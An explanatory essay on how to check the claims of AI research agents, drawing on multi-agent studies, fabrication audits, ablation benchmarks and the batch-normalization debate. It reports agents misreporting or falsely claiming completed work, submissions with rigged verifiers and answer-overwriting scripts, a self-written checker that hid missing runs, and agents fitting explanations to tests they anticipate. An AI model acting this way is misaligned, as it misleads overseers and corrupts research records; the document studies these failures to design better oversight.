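Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the model that sets the ceiling and to score the student. The research is meant to prepare for models whose work people can't reliably judge, and PGR can't be calculated for those models because the labels won't exist. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests studying when and why such methods work because that understanding could help people trust them in future high-stakes settings. The method that always chose the most common answer would fail on any problem where that answer was wrong, and without correct labels no score would reveal the failure.

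## A community of 936 research agents: who checks the interpretation

The monitor in Anthropic's August study compared each agent's description with its code, but it couldn't judge whether the agent's reasons were right. If agents write thousands of explanations, other agents will probably have to do most of the checking. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of how well agents do this.

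*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. People chose the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the rules left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most of the studies trained or probed openly available language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from.

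### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Few human papers come with records that would allow such a check. The agents reported that their main hypothesis was supported in just 22.6% of the studies, so they weren't reporting only successes.

They were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Maier reports that of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect. This mistake matters for claimed mechanisms because agents would test many of them by ablation. Suppose a component adds one point of accuracy, and an agent trains five copies of the model with it and five without. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of about one point, a standard t-test will miss the difference about seven times in ten. An agent that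 then writes "the component has no effect" has made a false claim from correct numbers, all of which can be traced to a file. To support the claim, the agent would need enough runs to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The errors were in the output files, so an audit that only recomputed the plot would have confirmed it.

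### Reading a paper and running its code

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. It flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Its referees that read a paper without running anything found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

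The likelihood ratio for such an objection is (11/16) / (10/16), or 1.1. An editor who began with even odds that a draft was broken would move only to 11 to 10 after reading the objection. With 16 pairs the true ratio could be somewhat better or worse, but there is little sign that the referees could tell the versions apart. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees objected to the disclosure. The journal's editor, also an agent, said they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If the three-quarters figure for overclaiming came from referees like these, it may be too high for the same reason.

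The editor did better by reading code. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, it looked through the programs behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In one submission, the verifier looked up the answer key. Another submission gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and in the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

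The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. An agent could find the leak without understanding the method, by noticing where the answers came from. Withdrawing the paper was right, but the result doesn't show that the method fails. The percentages fit 44 and 31 correct answers out of 48. If guessing would get half of them right, 31 out of 48 gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence of an effect.

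Running code also showed which criticisms were important. A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. So the referees often raised the right problem, and their major criticisms overturned conclusions more often than their minor ones. But about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, and an editor with only the referees' text would have had to guess which ones. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so these counts don't show how many studies were overturned.

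These results also cast doubt on the study's most favourable finding, that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported this finding, but also that the agents' research introduced far fewer new concepts. The researchers compared 202 agent papers with 202 matched human preprints. The agent papers scored about two points higher out of ten, both for rigour and for how well their claims fitted the evidence, but two Gemini models gave those scores from the text alone. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judge set-ups that the researchers tried failed a basic test with word-scrambled text, a placebo control that keeps a paper's vocabulary but removes its argument. Even if the scores are right, the whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for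 replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did no better than the human ones.

### Claims with no record behind them

The ledger made the agents' numbers unusually easy to trace. Agents without one often report work they didn't do. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then each attempted 15 of these projects, with no time limit. An automated judge compared every paper with its code and logs.

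None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of them, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work, the problem closest to fabrication, in 68. The judge also found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 of the 135 papers.

Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. The check was strict, since a single failed item failed the paper, and the judge was itself GPT-6 Astra. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with a model from a different developer, twice as many passed, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the judge.

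Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. These numbers were misreported rather than invented, and a program that only looks for a number somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of them. The researchers' own program also uses the surrounding text to identify which result a number should come from. Of the 85 numbers it certified, people judged 78 to be correctly sourced, but it could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers. A language model with the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

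Good records help an agent with this task. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an auditing agent with access to a research agent's structured records looked for corrupted claims among 50 that the research agent had reported. It scored an F1 of 0.965. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a checker finds most of the bad claims and raises few false alarms.

A research system can also stop invented numbers before they reach a draft. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that stores every value its experiments produce in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. If a number in the results section isn't in the registry, the system rejects the paper. When Liu and colleagues removed this check on ten topics, the number of papers that scored well enough for acceptance rose from three to five, but people who inspected those five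 found that three contained values that appeared in no record. Ten topics are too few to say how often this would happen.

The registry can confirm that a number was actually measured, but not that it means anything. In one study, the agent compared eight ways of doing cross-validation, a method for choosing between models when data are scarce. All eight gave identical results with zero bias, which suggests the experiment was broken. The zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed the check. Liu and colleagues conclude that verification is necessary but not sufficient.

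### Can agents plan the right ablation?

To check a claimed mechanism, an agent has to go beyond tracing numbers and think of an experiment that the original paper lacks, often a targeted ablation.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a language model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, and a panel of models compares them with the ones the authors ran. In the second, the model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which are compared with those the human reviewers asked for. The best model in the current version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched a target. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

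On ten papers from the first task, ten machine learning PhD students scored an F1 of 0.66, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Most of the difference came from precision, because a larger share of the students' proposals were ones the authors had used.

GPT-5.4 proposed few good ablations that nobody had run, so these explain little of its low score. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of its proposals and found that 58 matched the authors' ablations, while only seven of the other 47 were valuable. But matching the authors' ablations isn't always enough to test an explanation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper didn't include the comparison that later explained most of the model's success, so a language model that proposed exactly the same experiments would have missed it too.

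The models were better at proposing to remove a part than to change it, although 59% of the authors' ablations were changes. The changes the models did propose were often to settings such as the learning rate, not meaningful replacements for the part. This is a serious weakness for testing mechanisms such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's, because an agent that only deletes parts would not have proposed swapping that model's two modules for an ordinary transformer.

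#### Stating the expected effect first

Even a sensible ablation can mislead if it removes something another part needs. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method with two new parts: a way of representing the data, and a training objective that uses it. The representation alone may not improve the score, so an agent that tests it separately may throw it out. Testing the objective separately is meaningless because it can't work without the representation.

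DAGLoop is a research agent that plans around such dependencies. Before running an experiment, it writes down why a design decision should help, what effect it expects, what other decisions the effect depends on, and what result would count as success. It then measures

effect of decision i = f(C + i) − f(C)

where C is the set of decisions that i depends on and f is the score on the task. In the example, the agent compares the representation plus the objective with the representation alone. For the representation itself, the agent doesn't ask for a better score. It checks whether the representation has the property that the objective needs. If neither of two decisions is expected to work without the other, the agent tests them together and credits the pair.

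In a task about joining two database tables, for instance, the first decision was to build a fast lookup table, which only had to pass a set of correctness checks. The second decision was to search the table in a new way, which cut the running time from 74.8 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

Using the language model GLM-5.2, DAGLoop averaged 0.646 on 36 research and engineering tasks, compared with 0.583 for Terminus-2, a general-purpose agent. It did better on 19 tasks and worse on ten. The agents differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the planned ablations caused the higher average. But Wang and colleagues also removed parts of DAGLoop itself and tested the resulting versions on six tasks, using a different language model and running each version twice per task.

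| Version of DAGLoop | Average score on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.537 |
| Results listed in order of time instead of by decision | 0.517 |
| Each decision tested without the others it depends on | 0.500 |
| No tests of single decisions, only of the whole method | 0.491 |

The version in the bottom row kept the same planning and reviewing agents, so it is a reasonable control for the value of the ablations. The differences are small, but the full system came first on all six tasks. If the four versions were equally good, that would happen about one time in 4,000.

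So agents seem to build better methods when they have to say what each part should do and then test whether it does. It is less clear whether they also produce better explanations. When the expected effect is only a higher score, a rival explanation will usually predict the same result. Checks on intermediate properties test the explanation more directly. An agent that claimed a penalty improved accuracy by making its model smoother would have to measure smoothness, and if the model was no smoother than before, the explanation would be wrong. But even if the model was both smoother and more accurate, the accuracy could still come from another effect of the penalty.

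### Reviewers that share the author's errors

About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. The reason this matters is a selection effect. A reviewer doesn't see a random sample of mistakes. It sees the ones that the author failed to notice, and if the reviewer is the same model, those are the ones it is most likely to miss as well. The chance that neither notices a mistake is

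P(both miss it) = P(author misses it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the author did)

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 30% of all mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, 9% of mistakes get past both. But if the reviewer misses 80% of what the author missed, 24% get through, so the review catches only a fifth of the mistakes the author missed. Adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones that model is worst at detecting. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much the author's and reviewer's errors overlap for claimed mechanisms.

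A reviewer from the same model family may also be too generous. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite findings that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. Such a preference could have helped GPT-6 Astra in *Into the Unknown*, where it was both judge and highest scorer. But the judge from a different developer ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so favouritism probably isn't the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's lead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers from another family found errors that same-model reviewers missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

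Agents can share errors through their files too. In one project from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It wrote a checker that got its list of experiments from that program. The checker reported all 41 runs complete, and the agent trusted it in later reviews. A different model that relied on the checker would have made the same mistake. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' work logs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

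Some new systems try to make reviewers more independent. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that draws its review panels from different model families where it can. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the author revises the paper. This reviewer is independent and also runs code, but the system has completed only five final runs, and the outside AI reviewers who rated the results read only the papers.

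Different model families aren't fully independent either, because their developers train them on much of the same published research. If many machine-learning papers credit a new design for gains that came from tuning, models from every company may learn to make the same mistake.

Running code can settle whether a criticism is right, but someone has to think of the criticism first. If neither the author nor any reviewer considers the learning rate, nobody will write a script to test it. In AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation study, a person supplied the missing question in a second run by asking the system to check whether the strategies gave different results. This time they did, so the agent could compare them.

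## Choosing a test that separates rival explanations

Once someone has suggested that the learning rate explains the invented agent's gain, they still have to choose an experiment that could show it. Many obvious candidates, including another held-out run, would probably come out the same way whichever explanation is right. The following procedure removes those before anyone pays for them:

1. Write down the claimed mechanism and its best rivals, each in a form definite enough to rule something out.
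2. List candidate tests, such as targeted ablations, placebo controls and runs under changed conditions like those in the regime-shift check.
3. For each test, estimate how likely each outcome would be under each explanation.
4. Discard the tests on which the explanations agree.
5. Run the cheapest test that remains, update the odds, and repeat until one explanation is clearly ahead.

Agents may need help with the third step. The language models that diagnosed simulated organisms were good at comparing results with predictions but much worse at making the predictions.

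### Strong inference

Most of this procedure appears in Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964), which asked why some sciences advance much faster than others. Platt advised scientists to devise several hypotheses, find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, get a clean result, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain.

One of Platt's examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Attaching two different groups to the ring should give five different compounds if the bonds alternate between two kinds, but only three if the bonds are all the same. Chemists found three. A successful prediction, however precise, doesn't help to choose between rival theories that both make it. Niels Bohr's and Erwin Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, so measuring it to more decimal places can't favour either.

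Platt took the idea of working with several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned in 1897 that people with a single explanation grow fond of it and start forcing the facts to fit it. Platt also suggested asking what experiment could disprove any given explanation, and what hypothesis any given experiment could disprove.

Platt credited this habit with the rapid progress of molecular biology, but his evidence is limited. He drew his examples from successful fields and didn't look for fields that used the method and stalled.

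Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that a little thought would leave about five ways in which cells could make proteins, rather than fifty, and that a few experiments would then distinguish them. Thinking first still matters when an agent can run fifty experiments overnight, because if the rival explanations predict the same results for all fifty, running them won't change the odds between the explanations.

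### Putting a number on a test

Platt wanted experiments that exclude a hypothesis outright. Machine-learning experiments rarely do, because scores vary between runs and most explanations allow for some variation. Statisticians instead ask how much a test would reduce uncertainty on average.

Take smoothness and the learning rate at odds of 5 to 3, with overfitting already ruled out. Smoothness then has a probability p of 0.625. The uncertainty about which explanation is right, in bits, is

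H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty about which explanation is right is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. When one has a probability of 0.625, the uncertainty is 0.954 bits, the most that any test could remove.

Suppose an ablation removes the penalty but keeps the new learning rate. If smoothness caused the gain, the score will fall with a probability of, say, 0.9. If the learning rate caused it, the score will still fall by chance with a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of a fall is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.2, or 0.6375.

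| Result of the ablation | Probability | New odds, smoothness to learning rate | Probability of smoothness | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | 0.6375 | 5 × 0.9 to 3 × 0.2, or 15 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.523 bits |
| Score doesn't fall | 0.3625 | 5 × 0.1 to 3 × 0.8, or 5 to 24 | 0.17 | 0.663 bits |

The average uncertainty left after the ablation is 0.6375 × 0.523 + 0.3625 × 0.663, or about 0.574 bits. The ablation therefore reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.954 − 0.574, or about 0.38 bits.

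Another held-out run has a 0.9 probability of success under both explanations, so the odds stay at 5 to 3 whether it succeeds or fails. The uncertainty stays at 0.954 bits, so the run provides 0 bits of information about which explanation is correct.

The same calculation works for other candidates. The probabilities and costs below are invented too.

| Test and outcome | Probability if smoothness is the reason | Probability if the learning rate is | Information | Cost |
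|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another held-out run succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | Minutes |
| The model is smoother than the baseline | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.03 bits | Minutes |
| The gain is larger on noisy inputs than on clean ones | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 bits | Minutes |
| The score falls without the penalty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 bits | Ten training runs |

The ablation is the most informative, but comparing noisy and clean inputs needs no training, so that comparison should come first. If the gain is larger on noisy inputs, the odds become 20 to 3. A fall in the ablation would then take them to 30 to 1, provided the two results are independent under each explanation. Measuring smoothness is worth little because the penalty was meant to make the model smoother and probably did so whether or not that raised the accuracy. The measurement takes only minutes, though, and if the model were no smoother, the odds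 would drop to 1 to 6.

Statisticians call this quantity the expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls it the most popular criterion for choosing between models, citing 1967 work by Box and Hill.

An agent could use the criterion to choose its own experiments, but it has to ask for the right kind of information. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that scores each possible experiment by the sum of two terms:

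total information = information about which model is right + information about the numbers within each model

Both kinds of information are useful, and the system is designed to seek both. But an experiment can have a high total from the second term alone. For example, another held-out run would measure the agent's gain more precisely but provide no evidence about its cause. Anyone testing a claimed mechanism should therefore rank experiments by the first term.

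#### Severe testing

The calculation depends on the starting odds, which for an agent's explanations are mostly guesswork. Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard, which doesn't use these odds, a claim has evidence only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaw in it (Mayo, 2024). If the learning rate is the real reason, the held-out run has a 10% chance of going against the smoothness claim and the ablation has an 80% chance, so passing the ablation is much stronger evidence for the claim.

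Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. Someone who starts out 95% sure that smoothness, rather than the learning rate, is the reason will still be 95% sure after a good held-out score. They consider the claim probable, but nobody has tested it against the learning rate. The drawback of Mayo's standard is that a claim can be false in many ways, and the 80% covers only one of them.

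### Changing the quantity in between

In the invented case, if an ablation removes the penalty and the score falls, the penalty probably matters. But it might work by keeping the model's parameters small, for example, rather than by making the model smoother. Removing the penalty removes both effects, so the ablation can't distinguish between them.

The agent claims that the penalty makes the model smoother and that smoothness makes it more accurate. To test the second part, a researcher can keep the penalty but undo the smoothness, or drop the penalty and make the model smoother another way, such as by training it on slightly altered copies of the inputs. None of the earlier cases includes a clean test of this kind on a method's claimed mechanism. The best-known example is from batch normalization, whose explanation Lipton and Steinhardt criticized.

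#### Batch normalization

A neural network usually trains on small batches of examples. For each signal x inside the network, batch normalization computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch and passes on

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β, which let it restore the original scale if that helps. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported that an image classifier with this change matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of these networks reached a test error of 4.8% on ImageNet, the best published result at the time.

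Their explanation was that each layer's inputs keep shifting during training because the layers below it are also learning, so the layer has to keep readjusting. They called this internal covariate shift. Fixing the mean and variance of the inputs should reduce the shift and speed up training.

Three years later, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) reintroduced the shifts. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added random noise to the output of each batch normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and its distribution changed at every training step, so the distribution of each layer's inputs kept changing too. These inputs were less stable than those in a network without batch normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and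 much better than one without it.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of rescaling the signals, some of which made the inputs shift more than they do in a plain network. The table compares these experiments with simply removing batch normalization.

| Experiment | Expected if stable inputs are the reason | Expected if another effect is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove batch normalization | Training gets worse | Training gets worse | Worse |
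| Keep it, but shift the inputs with noise | Training gets worse | Little change | Little change |
| Use another rescaling that lets the inputs shift more | Training gets worse | Little change, if the rescaling shares that effect | Little change |

Removing batch normalization could not have shown that stabilising inputs was the wrong explanation for its benefit. Removal takes away all of the technique's effects, including stabilising inputs, so every explanation of why the technique helps predicts worse training. The result, like that of another held-out run, would have provided 0 bits of information about which explanation is right.

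The noise was strong enough that the plain network couldn't train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount to it. But this result also leaves room for a revised version of the original explanation, in which shifts may do damage by accumulating across layers. In the noisy network, the next batch normalization layer corrects much of each shift before more noise arrives, so shifts can't build up as they could in the plain network. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the simpler claim that each layer needs stable inputs, but weaker evidence against the revised one.

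Santurkar and colleagues therefore also measured a broader kind of shift. Training adjusts each layer in the direction of a gradient, which indicates how changing the layer's parameters would change the error. They computed a layer's gradient G, updated all the layers before it, computed the gradient again as G′, and took the size of the difference:

shift = ‖G − G′‖

If batch normalization reduced the shift, the difference between G and G′ should have been smaller with it, but it was similar or larger. In a simplified 25-layer network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, G and G′ were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained better. Huang and Yu (2020) nevertheless pursued the idea in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, proposing another measure of the shift and a method for limiting it. A vaguely defined quantity is hard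 to rule out because each new definition needs its own test.

#### What later work holds about the cause

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce. This is different from the smoothness of a model's answers in the invented example. When the loss changes gradually as the parameters change, a gradient remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can safely take bigger steps. The team measured this smoothing and proved part of it mathematically for a single added layer. But they didn't keep batch normalization and undo the smoothing, so they haven't put their own explanation through the kind of test that the old one failed.

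Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, reached a compatible result by controlling the learning rate. Their 110-layer network could train without batch normalization only at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the usual rate. At that rate, networks with and without batch normalization did equally well on test images. The network with batch normalization did better when trained at a higher rate, at which the network without it failed to train.

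They thought this was because signals in the plain network grow out of control from layer to layer after a large step, and normalizing them at every step prevents it. If so, updating the mean and variance only on every other batch shouldn't be enough to allow high learning rates. This is a more demanding prediction than a higher score, and their results matched it.

Why batch normalization helps is still an open question. Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, argue that smoothing alone may not explain its benefits and that several effects act together. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, calls the mechanism "largely unexplained" and offers a theory in which each normalization layer limits how sharply a network can respond to its inputs. The theory also implies a smoother loss landscape, but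 it assumes that the signals entering each layer vary a lot.

Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found an error in one of Santurkar and colleagues' mathematical results about the starting point of training. Their counterexample, a single neuron with three training examples, shows that batch normalization doesn't always improve the starting point, though it might still do so in many real networks. The error doesn't affect the noise experiment.

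Textbooks still disagree about why batch normalization works. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that covariate shift doesn't seem to be a valid explanation, while *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the shift and smoothing accounts as complementary but considers smoothing easier to test. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) simply presents internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalization solves.

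### Where the procedure can fail

The true explanation may not be among the rivals being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Kyle Stanford's argument that this has happened throughout the history of science. The evidence for Newton's mechanics also supported later theories that nobody had thought of yet. Philip Kitcher had earlier answered a related worry, that a theory might have rivals making exactly the same predictions. He thought that a merely possible rival is no reason to doubt a theory, and that critics should produce an actual one. That seems reasonable for well-established physics, but an agent's explanation may be an hour old, and perhaps nobody has looked for rivals.

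In the worked example, an incomplete list of explanations can make smoothness look too probable. Suppose "something else" has an initial probability of 0.3 and would also make a fall in the ablation 90% likely. After the fall, the odds of smoothness against the learning rate are still 15 to 2, but the probability of smoothness is 0.55, not 0.88. It therefore helps to keep "something else" as a row in the table and to note any results that would surprise every explanation on the list, such as a large rise in the score when the penalty is removed. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a criterion for choosing experiments that are good at revealing that the assumed model is wrong. Tests on the quantity in between also help, because they can count against an explanation before anyone knows the right one, as the noise experiment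 did with the shift explanation.

A prediction can also fail because of something other than the explanation. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need further assumptions to derive a prediction from it. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's nineteenth-century experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem objected that the experiment showed only that at least one of the particle theorists' assumptions was wrong, not necessarily the assumption that light consists of particles.

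Blaming another assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that there was an eighth planet, and found Neptune. They also supposed that a planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit instead.

The agent's ablation might show no fall in the score because the script loaded the old settings and left the penalty on. If there is a one-in-five chance that the script is faulty, and a faulty script is as likely to produce a fall as not, the expected information from the ablation drops from 0.38 bits to 0.23. A score that doesn't fall then moves the odds to about 5 to 12 instead of 5 to 24. Checking the script separately takes little effort and recovers the lost information. Adding noise to the plain network was a check of this kind, because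 it tested the assumption that the noise was strong enough to do harm.

The odds also assume that only one explanation is right. The penalty and the learning rate might both have raised the agent's score, so "both" belongs on the list of explanations. Testing it takes four versions of the model, with and without the penalty at each of the old and new learning rates. Sometimes a gain can't be divided between two changes because it requires both. In Bjorck and colleagues' experiments, batch normalization didn't improve accuracy at the low learning rate, and the high rate was unusable without it.

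Finally, an agent that knows which test is coming can fit its explanation to the test. Platt tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who explained to a class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that it is shorter, the professor said that was easy to understand and gave a different reason. An agent that privately ran the ablation first could likewise write its explanation to match the result. By Mayo's standard, repeating the ablation would then not test the explanation, because the agent would have written a different one if the result had been different.

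To prevent this, an evaluator can wait until the agent has submitted its explanation and then draw the deciding test at random from a list the agent hasn't seen. The agent could still guess the obvious tests, such as removing the penalty, and try them before submitting, so the list should include some tests that need data or models the agent doesn't have.
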